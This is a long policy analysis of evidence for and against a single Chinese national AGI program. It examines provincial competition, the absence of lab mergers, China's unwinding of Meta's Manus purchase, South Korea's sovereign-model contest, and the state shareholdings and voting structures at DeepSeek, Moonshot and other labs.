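Local governments are part of the reason the field is so crowded. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in May 2026, describes the incentives. Provincial and city officials win promotion through visible achievements in fields that Beijing has marked as important, and they must produce them within their terms of office. A successful AI company in the neighboring province does not help an official's career, so officials copy whatever policy has worked elsewhere and try to offer a little more.

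Cities bid for AI companies most visibly with computing vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of what a company spends on renting chips. The NDRC encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and many other places now issue them. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. The larger reward for industrial products suggests that reaching AGI is not the city's main aim.

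David Lin argues that provincial governments often work against Beijing's priorities by financing rival champions, sometimes in one another's territory. Anhui's AI plan gives regional competition as the reason for its investments. The Jamestown Foundation, however, used the same province's three-year AGI action plan as evidence of a national strategy. Both readings can be partly right, since officials who want to impress Beijing will write "AGI" into a plan if they think Beijing wants to see it. Lin cites the American Affairs essay for part of his case, so the two sources are not fully independent.

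In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. If Beijing acted on this complaint, it might close or merge some of the local labs and data centers. The aim would more likely be to stop provinces from wasting money, as they did earlier on solar panels, than to start a national AGI program, though foreign observers could easily mistake the closures and mergers for one. The choice of labs would help show the motive. Closing a little-used provincial institute would save money, but merging Moonshot into DeepSeek would be hard to justify as a way to cut waste.

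Provincial rivalry also hinders such mergers. Each deal would deprive some city of its champion and of the jobs and tax revenue the city had paid for, so its leaders would probably resist. American Affairs concludes that the central government is indulging several approaches to AI and has not settled on one.

### The missing merger

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of two Chinese frontier labs merging on the SASAC pattern, or of the government pressing one private lab to buy another.

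The closest events to consolidation took place inside companies. Caixin's *腾讯合并混元多模态和大语言模型部门 姚顺雨带队* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Tencent combined its language model department with the one that builds models for images and other media, and put the researcher Yao Shunyu in charge. Tencent said it wanted its teams to work together more efficiently. Alibaba had merged two consumer units into one Qwen group in December 2025. Both were ordinary reorganizations by a single owner, but keyword alerts like those CSET proposed would flag them if they searched the news for "merger" and "large model".

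The absence of a directed merger is weak evidence against a single program. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders had a 30% chance of seeing such a merger by now under a single program and a 5% chance under industrial policy. The likelihood ratio for seeing none is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.7, so an observer who gave a single program a 10% probability would lower it to about 8%. The ratio is close to 1 because a program could keep its teams apart, as the Manhattan Project did for a while and as CRRC still did after its merger.

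### Why China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

In the clearest case of state intervention in the ownership of a Chinese AI company, the government prevented Meta from acquiring the company behind Manus. Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect developed the early version. After the product succeeded in the spring of 2025, the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. On December 29, 2025, it announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

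On January 8 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. On April 27 an office under the NDRC that reviews foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it, according to CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), had integrated its operations.

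The notice gave no reasons and Chinese law allows no appeal, so the explanations come from lawyers. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, infers that officials objected to losing advanced technology, skilled people and data connected with China, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape their rules. He thinks the wish to keep a leading Chinese company from American ownership may have mattered most. An analysis published by the legal directory Chambers adds another motive: if officials had allowed the deal, more founders would have built a product in China, moved the company abroad and sold it to an American giant.

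The legal argument was broad, because it applied Chinese law to what was on paper an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. China's investment law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and the notice referred to the "Manus project" rather than naming a company. Chambers reads this as a sign that the regulator looked at where the technology and the team had come from and gave little weight to where the company was registered.

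Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Separating the two companies' data took longer. In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the acquisition and that they could restore it from their own backups, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

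The Chinese state can undo a completed sale between two companies registered abroad, even when the buyer is one of the richest companies in the world. The security review that gives it this power applies to foreign investors and can end in approval, conditional approval or prohibition. But it does not let the NDRC order two Chinese labs to merge or assign a company's staff to a state project.

Manus afterwards became independent again, although the government had enough power over this well-known team that it could have steered it toward a favored lab if it was gathering talent for a single program. In October, Peng reported, Manus raised more than $500 million, was reopening its Beijing office and planned to concentrate on personal assistants.

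The Manus order is weak evidence of a single AGI program because a government with an ordinary industrial policy would probably have done the same. Zhou compares the Chinese review to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can also stop foreign purchases on security grounds. The order does match the reported measures to keep DeepSeek's employees in the country, since officials in both cases stopped people and technology from leaving China.

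### Measuring concentration

Counting company names is a poor way to measure consolidation, because a lab with a few hundred chips counts as much as ByteDance. Economists have a better measure for markets, and it works for labs too. Take each lab's share of all the compute used for training, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of labs = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

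Here s₁ is the first lab's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. Squaring gives large labs more weight. The result is the number of equal-sized labs that would produce the same concentration.

| Shares of training compute | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of labs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labs with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |
| Three labs with a third each | 0.33 | 3 |
| One lab with 70%, six with 5% each | 0.505 | about 2 |

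In the last row, one of the seven labs would have most of the resources needed to train a very large model, although a newspaper could still truthfully report that seven companies were competing.

By this measure, small exits also matter less than a merger of large companies. For example, four large companies with 20% of the compute each and four startups with 5% each give an effective number of 5.9. If two of the startups leave and the large companies split their compute equally, the number falls to 4.8. If two of the large companies merge instead and all the startups survive, it falls to 4.0, even though the market loses only one company rather than two.

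A falling number would be a reason to look more closely, but it would not show who caused the fall, since a price war can concentrate compute as much as a ministry can. The measure also does not detect shared control, because ten equal labs that all take orders from one authority still count as ten.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the figure for China with any confidence. Labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, and some have reason to hide it because of US export controls. Chinese companies also use data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which a survey of sites in China would miss. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so a company's total capacity is a poor guide to how much computing power it uses for training.

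Capital expenditure is the usual proxy for computing power, and it suggests that compute is much more concentrated than the number of developers implies. Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, more than 100 times Zhipu's revenue. But such totals include buildings and machines for other purposes, and they attribute rented capacity to its owner rather than to the developer using it. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba, which also owns about an eighth of MiniMax's shares. If MiniMax used those services to train its models, the chips would appear in Alibaba's accounts.

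## What a "national team" designation commits a company to

The Chinese government has given many AI companies official titles without merging the country's frontier labs. Since 2017 the press has called the holders of one such title China's AI "national team", which implies that they work under central direction. Whether they did depends on what the companies received, what they owed in return and whether they could refuse. State-owned companies are a separate case, because SASAC, as their owner, can give them AI duties.

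### China's open innovation platforms

In November 2017 the science ministry held a meeting to start carrying out the State Council's AI plan. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, the ministry used the meeting to name four companies to build "open innovation platforms", which are collections of AI software, data and tools for smaller companies to use. Baidu's platform was for self-driving cars, Alibaba's for city management, Tencent's for medical images and iFlytek's for speech. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and ten more companies in August 2019. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists the fields of those ten, including basic software and hardware for Huawei and smart homes for Xiaomi.

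China's Ministry of Science and Technology set the terms in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). A company chose its own field and applied, and a panel of experts judged the applications. The company had to pay most of the cost and report to the ministry every year. It also had to do research in its field, turn the results into products, share data sets and software, and help smaller firms build on them. The ministry could close a platform if the company could no longer run it or if it harmed society. CSET's note to its translation describes a right to close any platform at any time for any reason, which goes further than the text. The rules would not have stopped a company from continuing its own AI work after losing its platform.

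In return, the companies mainly got access to things they could not easily buy. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), Baidu got space to test its vehicles, Alibaba got access to city infrastructure, and Tencent got access to public medical data. iFlytek got access to courts and worked with those in Shanghai on case-handling software, while SenseTime got access to surveillance systems. These were real advantages, but DigiChina judged that companies would probably have built such platforms without any central plan.

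The scheme divided up fields but left the companies separate. In principle the ministry allowed one platform per field, and no rule required two companies to pool their researchers or train a model together. Yu quotes an official slogan that fits this arrangement: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The fields were only loosely divided. SenseTime had "smart vision", Yitu "vision computing", Megvii "image sensing" and Hikvision "video sensing", and many of the fifteen companies competed in one another's fields.

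The titles were also a poor guide to who would build China's best general-purpose models, and an observer who took the 2019 "national team" for the beginnings of an AGI program would have watched the wrong companies. None of the fifteen fields was general AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't exist yet, and Xiaomi, which released its MiMo models six years later, held the title for smart homes.

### The state-backed institutes

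A state-backed institute would be a natural place to house a single program's researchers, since the government already helps fund it and it has no private shareholders to object. The most likely candidates are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), BIGAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Recent figures for their staff and computing power are hard to find, so they have to be judged mostly by their sponsors and models.

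Beijing's city government and one of its districts support BAAI, which was founded in 2018. labindex's *BAAI*, an entry in an anonymous online directory, lists Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Meituan among its founding members and estimates its annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan ($420 million to $700 million). That would make each year's budget roughly equal to what Zhipu raised by going public, but the source is too weak to rely on. BAAI was once at the front of the field. Its Wu Dao 2.0 model of 2021 had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Emu3.5, released in October 2025 to work with text, images and video, has about 34 billion. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao work, is also a founder of Zhipu, so expertise from this state-backed institute helped to build a private lab.

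BIGAI has the clearest AGI mission of the four. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its best-known system, presented in January 2024, is a virtual child called Tong Tong, which is very different from the large language models on which DeepSeek and its rivals compete. If Beijing had decided that those models were the way to AGI, BIGAI would be an odd choice to put at the center.

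The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the companies' approach. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes the laboratory's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. In July 2025 the laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work built by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further. Anyone could download Qwen3, so the laboratory needed no special power over Alibaba to use it. The release suggests that Alibaba was ahead in general-purpose models and the state-backed laboratory was adapting its work.

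Peng Cheng Laboratory has stood out for its computing power. Its Cloud Brain II, built from Huawei's Ascend chips, reached about 1,000 petaflops in 2020, two and a half times what the Wuhan center had in 2024. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a 2023 analysis, describes the laboratory as leading one of several efforts to organize scarce computing power for training models. But 1,000 petaflops is only what about 1,000 H100 chips provide. Unless the laboratory has added far more computing power since 2020, it could not train a model to match the best from Alibaba or ByteDance.

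The four institutes are in three cities and pursue different kinds of AI. Any of them could still become the core of a program. The first sign would probably be well-known researchers from private labs starting to appear on that institute's papers, or ceasing to publish altogether.

### South Korea's public contest

South Korea openly selects national AI teams and eliminates them in rounds. The government launched the contest in June 2025 to get a "sovereign" foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that Korean companies build themselves without depending on foreign suppliers. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the goal is at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, so the target rises whenever OpenAI or DeepSeek releases a better model.

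In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the ministry turned down Kakao, KT and others, and planned to drop one team every six months. Each team is a consortium, and NC AI's included the state research institute ETRI. The winners had promised to let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

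In the first cut, in January 2026, the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. It eliminated NC AI for scoring too low. It eliminated Naver Cloud, the cloud arm of Korea's largest search company, because it did not consider the company's model original enough. The model used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then offered one extra place, which the losing teams could also apply for. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not considering it. The place went to a startup, Motif Technologies.

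In August the ministry eliminated Motif too and kept the other three teams, although Motif's model had scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, so Motif's 10-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points in the contest. Users gave Motif 14.1 points out of 25, while the average for the four teams was 17.6, according to *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026). That 3.5-point shortfall was larger than the lead over Upstage that Motif had gained from the index. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores.

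The prize is mainly computing power. For the third round, which began in September, each remaining team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. An official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) said renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027 and support them until the end of that year.

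A company that is cut loses this support and some of its reputation, but it can go on training models. 남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, found that Naver, NC AI and Motif were taking their AI into fields such as defense, shipbuilding and robotics. Unlike the Manhattan Project's cancellation of the centrifuge, these cuts reduce only the number of companies the state subsidizes, not the number competing in the market.

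The government has since begun to doubt that a contest is enough. In October it announced a separate "frontier AI" project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in state funding, more than 20 times what the contest had cost by September. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would buy shares, possibly in a new company that several developers form together, and private investors would have to match its investment.

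This is much closer to a single program. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the government had asked the contestants whether giving each of them more chips would close the gap with the leading models, and that they had favored concentrating resources. He also described the future model as a strategic asset for national security. An outsider who learned only that a government was putting 10,000 chips and its top developers into one company would have good reason to suspect a national AGI program.

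The details officials gave in public weaken the suspicion. Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for equality with the richest American companies and named China's best open models as his target. The contest's finalists can choose whether to join the frontier project, and companies that never entered the contest can apply. In early October the ministry had not decided whether to create a joint company. It hoped to invite applications in December, once parliament had approved the budget. Choi Kyoung-jin, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), complained that the government still had to say what the project was meant to achieve.

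### A checklist for designations

The table lists five questions about what a "national team" title obliges a company to do, with answers for Baidu's 2017 platform and for Upstage, a startup still in the Korean contest.

| Question | Answer that would suggest a single program | Baidu, self-driving platform | Upstage, Korean contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the title exclusive? | Yes, and rivals have to stop | One platform per field, but rivals could keep working | Three teams hold it, and others can still train models |
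| Does it bring resources? | First claim on scarce chips | Places to test cars; Baidu paid most costs | About 1,000 chips for six months, plus data |
| Must the company share weights or staff? | It hands both to a state team | It shares data and software and keeps its staff | It opens its model to other companies and keeps its staff |
| What happens if it refuses? | It loses chips it already owns, or permission to train | The rules set no penalty | It loses state support |
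| Is there a technical goal? | AGI, or a step that only AGI requires | Better self-driving technology | 95% of the performance of the leading models |

The most useful question is whether a company can refuse the designation. Baidu had applied for its designation, and in Korea, Naver Cloud turned down a second chance and kept its business. Government support is a weaker guide, because governments also give chips to companies they don't want to direct.

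The Korean contest is a parallel program in which one ministry funds several teams and drops those that fall behind. Its goal is to keep up with the leading models, and the ministry has not made AGI the target. But if an American or Chinese lab built AGI, a team that had to reach 95% of that system's performance would also be aiming at something very close to AGI.

The checklist works only for obligations that outsiders can see, and a company may face the heaviest ones without being designated a "national team" member. DeepSeek was never one of the fifteen platform companies, yet the controls that Zhejiang reportedly placed on its investors and staff go further than anything the platform rules required of Baidu.

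## State shareholdings in AI labs and who controls the votes

The state has owned part of DeepSeek since June 2026, though the company never had a "national team" title. Ownership seems to be stronger evidence of state direction than a title when it comes with votes, because voting is how owners can usually tell a company what to do. However, an investor can own a large part of a lab without having a vote.

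### How to read a shareholding

A share normally carries a claim on profits, called an economic interest, and a vote on the company's decisions. Founders who want to raise money without investors interfering can separate the claim from the vote. Some issue themselves shares with extra votes. Others make investors put their money into a limited partnership, which buys the shares. The investors become limited partners, who supply the money and collect the returns. A general partner runs the partnership and casts its votes, and may have put in almost no money.

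State money often reaches a lab through several such layers, and the state's economic interest in the lab is the product of the percentages held at each layer. If a state fund owns 40% of a partnership that owns 10% of a lab, its interest in the lab is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. Its voting power depends on who the general partner is. The fund probably has no vote if the founder is the general partner, but it casts the votes of the whole 10% if it is the general partner itself.

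Shareholders also gain powers at set thresholds of votes. Under Chinese company law, holders of a tenth of the votes in a limited liability company can call a special meeting. Merging the company, dissolving it or changing its articles of association (its internal rules) requires two-thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block these changes. Shareholders vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles provide otherwise. An unlisted company's articles can therefore matter more to who controls it than its list of shareholders, and outsiders seldom see them.

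### DeepSeek's June round

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for its first three years. In April 2026 Liang put in new capital that raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to Liu in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. By then, outside investors were also seeking to invest. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, relayed reports in May that the state's semiconductor fund might lead DeepSeek's funding round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led it himself, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

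The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Two people described its terms to The Information, and *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) summarized that account. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the retailer JD.com, the game company NetEase and the investment firm IDG 3 billion each. All had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed. They got no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years, but they got financial information and a first chance to invest in later rounds.

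The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund that put about 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, with votes and without the lock-up. The company's July filing with the business registry confirms that the fund holds its shares directly. The filing shows the fund with about 0.28% of DeepSeek and Liang's partnership with 8.52%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Tencent had a little over 33% of the partnership, which works out at 2.8% of DeepSeek. Tencent therefore had ten times the fund's economic interest but, unlike the fund, no vote.

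With 0.28% of the votes, the fund could not call a meeting or block a decision. The exception would matter more if the fund also had rights that a registry filing does not show. A commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), suggested that the fund has a say on matters of computing power and that the other outside investors got no board seats. But it also credited Liang with 100% of the votes, which cannot be literally true if the fund has any, and it warned that nobody had officially confirmed the terms. No report says outright that the fund can appoint a director.

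### The October round

Four months later DeepSeek raised about twice as much. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described a round of nearly $16 billion that brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek's updated registration in November listed the investors and their shares. The new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, had 31 outside partners, including the state telecom carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, the brokerages CITIC Securities and CICC, and a fund linked to the insurer China Life. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cited media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the round.

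If the 27% is right, state investors put in about 28 billion yuan and received roughly 4.6% of DeepSeek, based on the valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. But nearly all of that money went into the partnership, and 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, found that the partners again got no votes. The table shows how three of these partners invested through the partnership and compares them with the national AI fund.

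| Investor | Share of the October partnership | Partnership's share of DeepSeek | Economic interest in DeepSeek | Votes in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (October money only) | 9.57% | 17.27% | 1.65% | None |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 17.27% | 1.32% | None |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 17.27% | 0.50% | None |
| National AI fund | Holds shares directly | – | 0.39% | Yes, according to reports on the June round |

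China Mobile, a central state-owned enterprise, invested about 8 billion yuan, judging by what Tencent paid for its own stake. China Mobile now has more than three times the AI fund's economic interest but no say in the company's decisions. The AI fund also bought more shares in the second round, without which the new capital would have reduced its stake to about 0.23%. The registration figures in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) imply that the fund spent roughly another billion yuan and reached 0.3925%.

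Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the small company that is the general partner of both partnerships. It owns only 0.0001% of the October partnership but controls 24.3% of DeepSeek through the two partnerships. Liang holds another 25.6% directly. An older partnership, in which most of the economic interest appears to be his, holds 49.7%. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) put his total economic interest at about 67%, down from 81.6% in August. If he also controls the older partnership's votes, as most accounts assume, he votes every share except the state fund's 0.39%.

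Liang's position in the negotiations seems to have been equally strong. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reported that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own requirements did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told the terms were not negotiable, and DeepSeek turned down at least one prospective investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. This is hard to reconcile with a program using the round to take control of the company, since the easiest first step would have been to give every state investor the terms the AI fund got.

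Still, DeepSeek's vetting of investors may not have been entirely its own idea. In June, Liang's team insisted on knowing who was behind every fund that invested. Liang may simply have wanted patient owners, but officials in Zhejiang had reportedly been screening the company's potential investors a year earlier.

### Founders, rivals and state bodies at the other labs

In August 2026, the corporate-records company WireScreen traced the owners of five Chinese labs: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. Moonshot's Beijing company had thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But when WireScreen followed each fund back to its own investors, it found eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1% (*Built and Owned*, 2026). The national pension fund held 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, SASAC 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1%, and the smallest holder, a district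 asset office, 0.1%.

The state's economic interest in Moonshot was far larger than in DeepSeek. But Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of the Beijing company, so he could outvote all eighteen bodies even if they had votes and cast them together. The figures also leave out Moonshot's holding company abroad, whose register is not public, so the state's share of the whole group could be noticeably different.

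MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company with a minority of its shares because his carry extra votes. His holding vehicles owned 22.7% of the shares after the company sold new ones in July, and WireScreen put founder control at 72.1% of the votes when MiniMax listed in January. No single founder dominates Zhipu, where eight shareholders with a combined 30.2% have agreed to act together. Government bodies hold 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University holds 3.5%. StepFun's ownership is the least clear, because the company had recently changed its legal form and its new shareholder register was not yet available. Several Shanghai state investors had joined its January funding round.

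Like the state, Tencent and Alibaba have invested in competing labs, Tencent in all five and Alibaba in three, although both companies build frontier models themselves. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. Estimates of its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36%, and neither company has confirmed a figure. Nobody supposes that Tencent runs the five labs as one project, though many foreign analysts would see the same holdings by a single ministry as a sign of at least a parallel program. Tencent has an obvious commercial reason to diversify, and a state fund manager may have the same reason.

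### Why state investors may not act together

The eighteen holdings add up to 18.1%, but the total can give the impression of a single state shareholder, when these bodies have different aims. The pension fund has to earn returns for future pensioners. Shenzhen and Yangzhou want local companies, jobs and tax revenue. CITIC Securities has a business reason to be close to DeepSeek, which has hired it to prepare a stock market listing.

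Most of the bodies that hold stakes in Moonshot are also several steps from any decision. They put money into a fund, and the fund's manager, often a private firm, chose Moonshot and deals with the company. Some may barely know they own part of it. These chains of ownership can be very long. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, ICBC and other banks had acquired tiny stakes in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund, which exists to finance environmental projects.

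Zhipu's eight controlling shareholders made an agreement to act together, which the company disclosed in its prospectus. Nobody has reported a similar agreement among Moonshot's eighteen government owners or DeepSeek's state investors. If one came to light, it would be much better evidence of central direction than another purchase of the same size, though it wouldn't reveal what the investors had been told to aim for.

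State money is also so common in Chinese technology that finding it in a lab is no surprise. According to figures from the data provider Zerone, cited by Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The money comes from national funds, local funds and state-owned companies, and private managers invest some of it. A successful startup that had raised several large rounds without any of this money would be unusual. DeepSeek had no outside investors before June, so it was not an exception to this pattern.

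Cheng's report in May took a different view, calling the purchase of Moonshot shares by Beijing and Shanghai state funds and China Mobile one of the clearest signs that the "national team" was consolidating around a few AI champions. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told her paper that such investors bring computing power and data as well as money. A lab that depends on them for chips might do what they ask, which gives Cheng's view some support. But Meituan's venture arm led that round, and China Mobile later bought into DeepSeek too. Backing two rivals fits a parallel program or industrial policy better than a single program.

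### Golden shares, Party committees and legal duties

A small stake can carry great power if the company's articles of association attach special rights to it. In China such a stake is officially called a "special management share", but most people call it a golden share. In the best-known case, in April 2021, a company backed by the internet regulator and other state bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar deal a year earlier gave a state investor a veto over some content decisions at the social network Weibo. State-backed investors have since taken 1% stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent. The companies involved run news, video or social media services, and the main purpose of the stakes seems to be control over what the public sees.

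For now, the AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks more like an ordinary minority stake on better terms than a golden share. Like a golden share, it is tiny and carries a right that other outside investors lack. But a golden share usually costs its holder very little, and the fund seems to have paid the same price as everyone else. It paid a billion yuan for 0.28%, which implies a value of about 350 billion yuan for the company, in line with estimates at the time. No one has reported that the fund has a veto.

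That could change even if the percentages stay the same. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026), DeepSeek filed new articles of association, recorded another change of investors and added telecom services to its permitted business on the same day in late November. The registry notice does not include the text of the articles. DeepSeek reportedly plans to file a prospectus in Shanghai around the end of 2026, in which it would have to disclose who controls the company and how.

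The Communist Party also has a formal presence inside companies. Any company with at least three Party members is supposed to have a Party organization, and company law requires the company to make room for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, its formal role is weaker. It is meant to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law. Its actual influence varies a great deal and is very hard to see from outside. Since almost every large Chinese company has a Party organization, the presence of one in an AI lab is not evidence of a national AGI program.

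Several laws require companies to help the state, regardless of ownership. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police and security agencies. These laws are a good reason to worry about what happens to a lab's data, but on their face they don't let an official choose what a lab trains next. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 comes closer because it allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, after the country's leaders have declared a mobilization. If the state used this law to take a lab's chips, that would be a strong sign that it had taken charge, and a declared mobilization would be hard to miss.

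### Whether Beijing needs shares at all

Many people who follow China would say that shareholder votes are the wrong measure of state control. In their view, Liang's 99% stake in Hangzhou Chengce protects him from Tencent but not from the Party, and he would work on whatever senior leaders told him to, however many shares he held.

There is plenty of evidence that the state can influence companies without owning shares in them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. Just over two years later Ma gave up control of the company without the state having to buy him out, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Neither the order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus nor the pressure on Moonshot to move its legal home depended on owning shares. Wang Peng cited DeepSeek's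 reported move to Huawei's chips as an example of what state capital can do, but that report came before the state fund had invested. If the state did influence the move, it did so before it held any shares.

However, these cases mostly show that Beijing can block a sale, hold up a listing or keep people in the country. Getting several hundred researchers to produce a better model is a different kind of task, because officials can't easily tell whether a disappointing result is due to reluctant researchers or a hard problem. A government might well prefer a willing founder to one forced to cooperate, and Liang already says he wants to build AGI. So the objection is right that the state can stop labs from doing things, but it is less certain that the state can direct their research.

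If it is right about both, share purchases become even weaker evidence of a single program. In the earlier invented example, the chance of such a purchase was 80% under a single program and 60% under industrial policy. A government that can command a lab without paying has less reason to buy part of it. If that lowers the 80% to 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer who learns that a state fund has invested should not change their estimate.

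By the same reasoning, if votes don't limit what Beijing can do, Liang's near-total control of them is poor evidence that DeepSeek is free to choose its own work. The AI fund's 0.39% wouldn't show whether the state controls the lab either. Changes in what the lab does would be better evidence, for example if, with no commercial reason, DeepSeek dropped a product its customers were paying for, stopped publishing its models, or handed its chips to a competitor.

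## Whether China's national computing network combines data centers or only schedules them

A state that could make many data centers work as one computer could gather chips for an AGI project without buying into a lab or seizing anyone's machines. China has been linking its data centers since 2022, and officials now describe the result as one national network. What the links show about an AGI program depends on whether the data centers work together on one training job, which is called aggregation, or the network sends separate jobs to whichever data center has free capacity, which is called scheduling. As of December 2026, the network mainly schedules jobs, although some of its engineers are also working on aggregation.

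### From western data centers to a national marketplace

The network grew out of a plan to move computing to cheap electricity. Companies in eastern China produce most of the data, but land and power are expensive there, while the west has plenty of both. On February 17, 2022, the government launched the plan as "Eastern Data, Western Computing", with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts it as China's fourth national transfer project, after earlier ones for water, electricity and gas.

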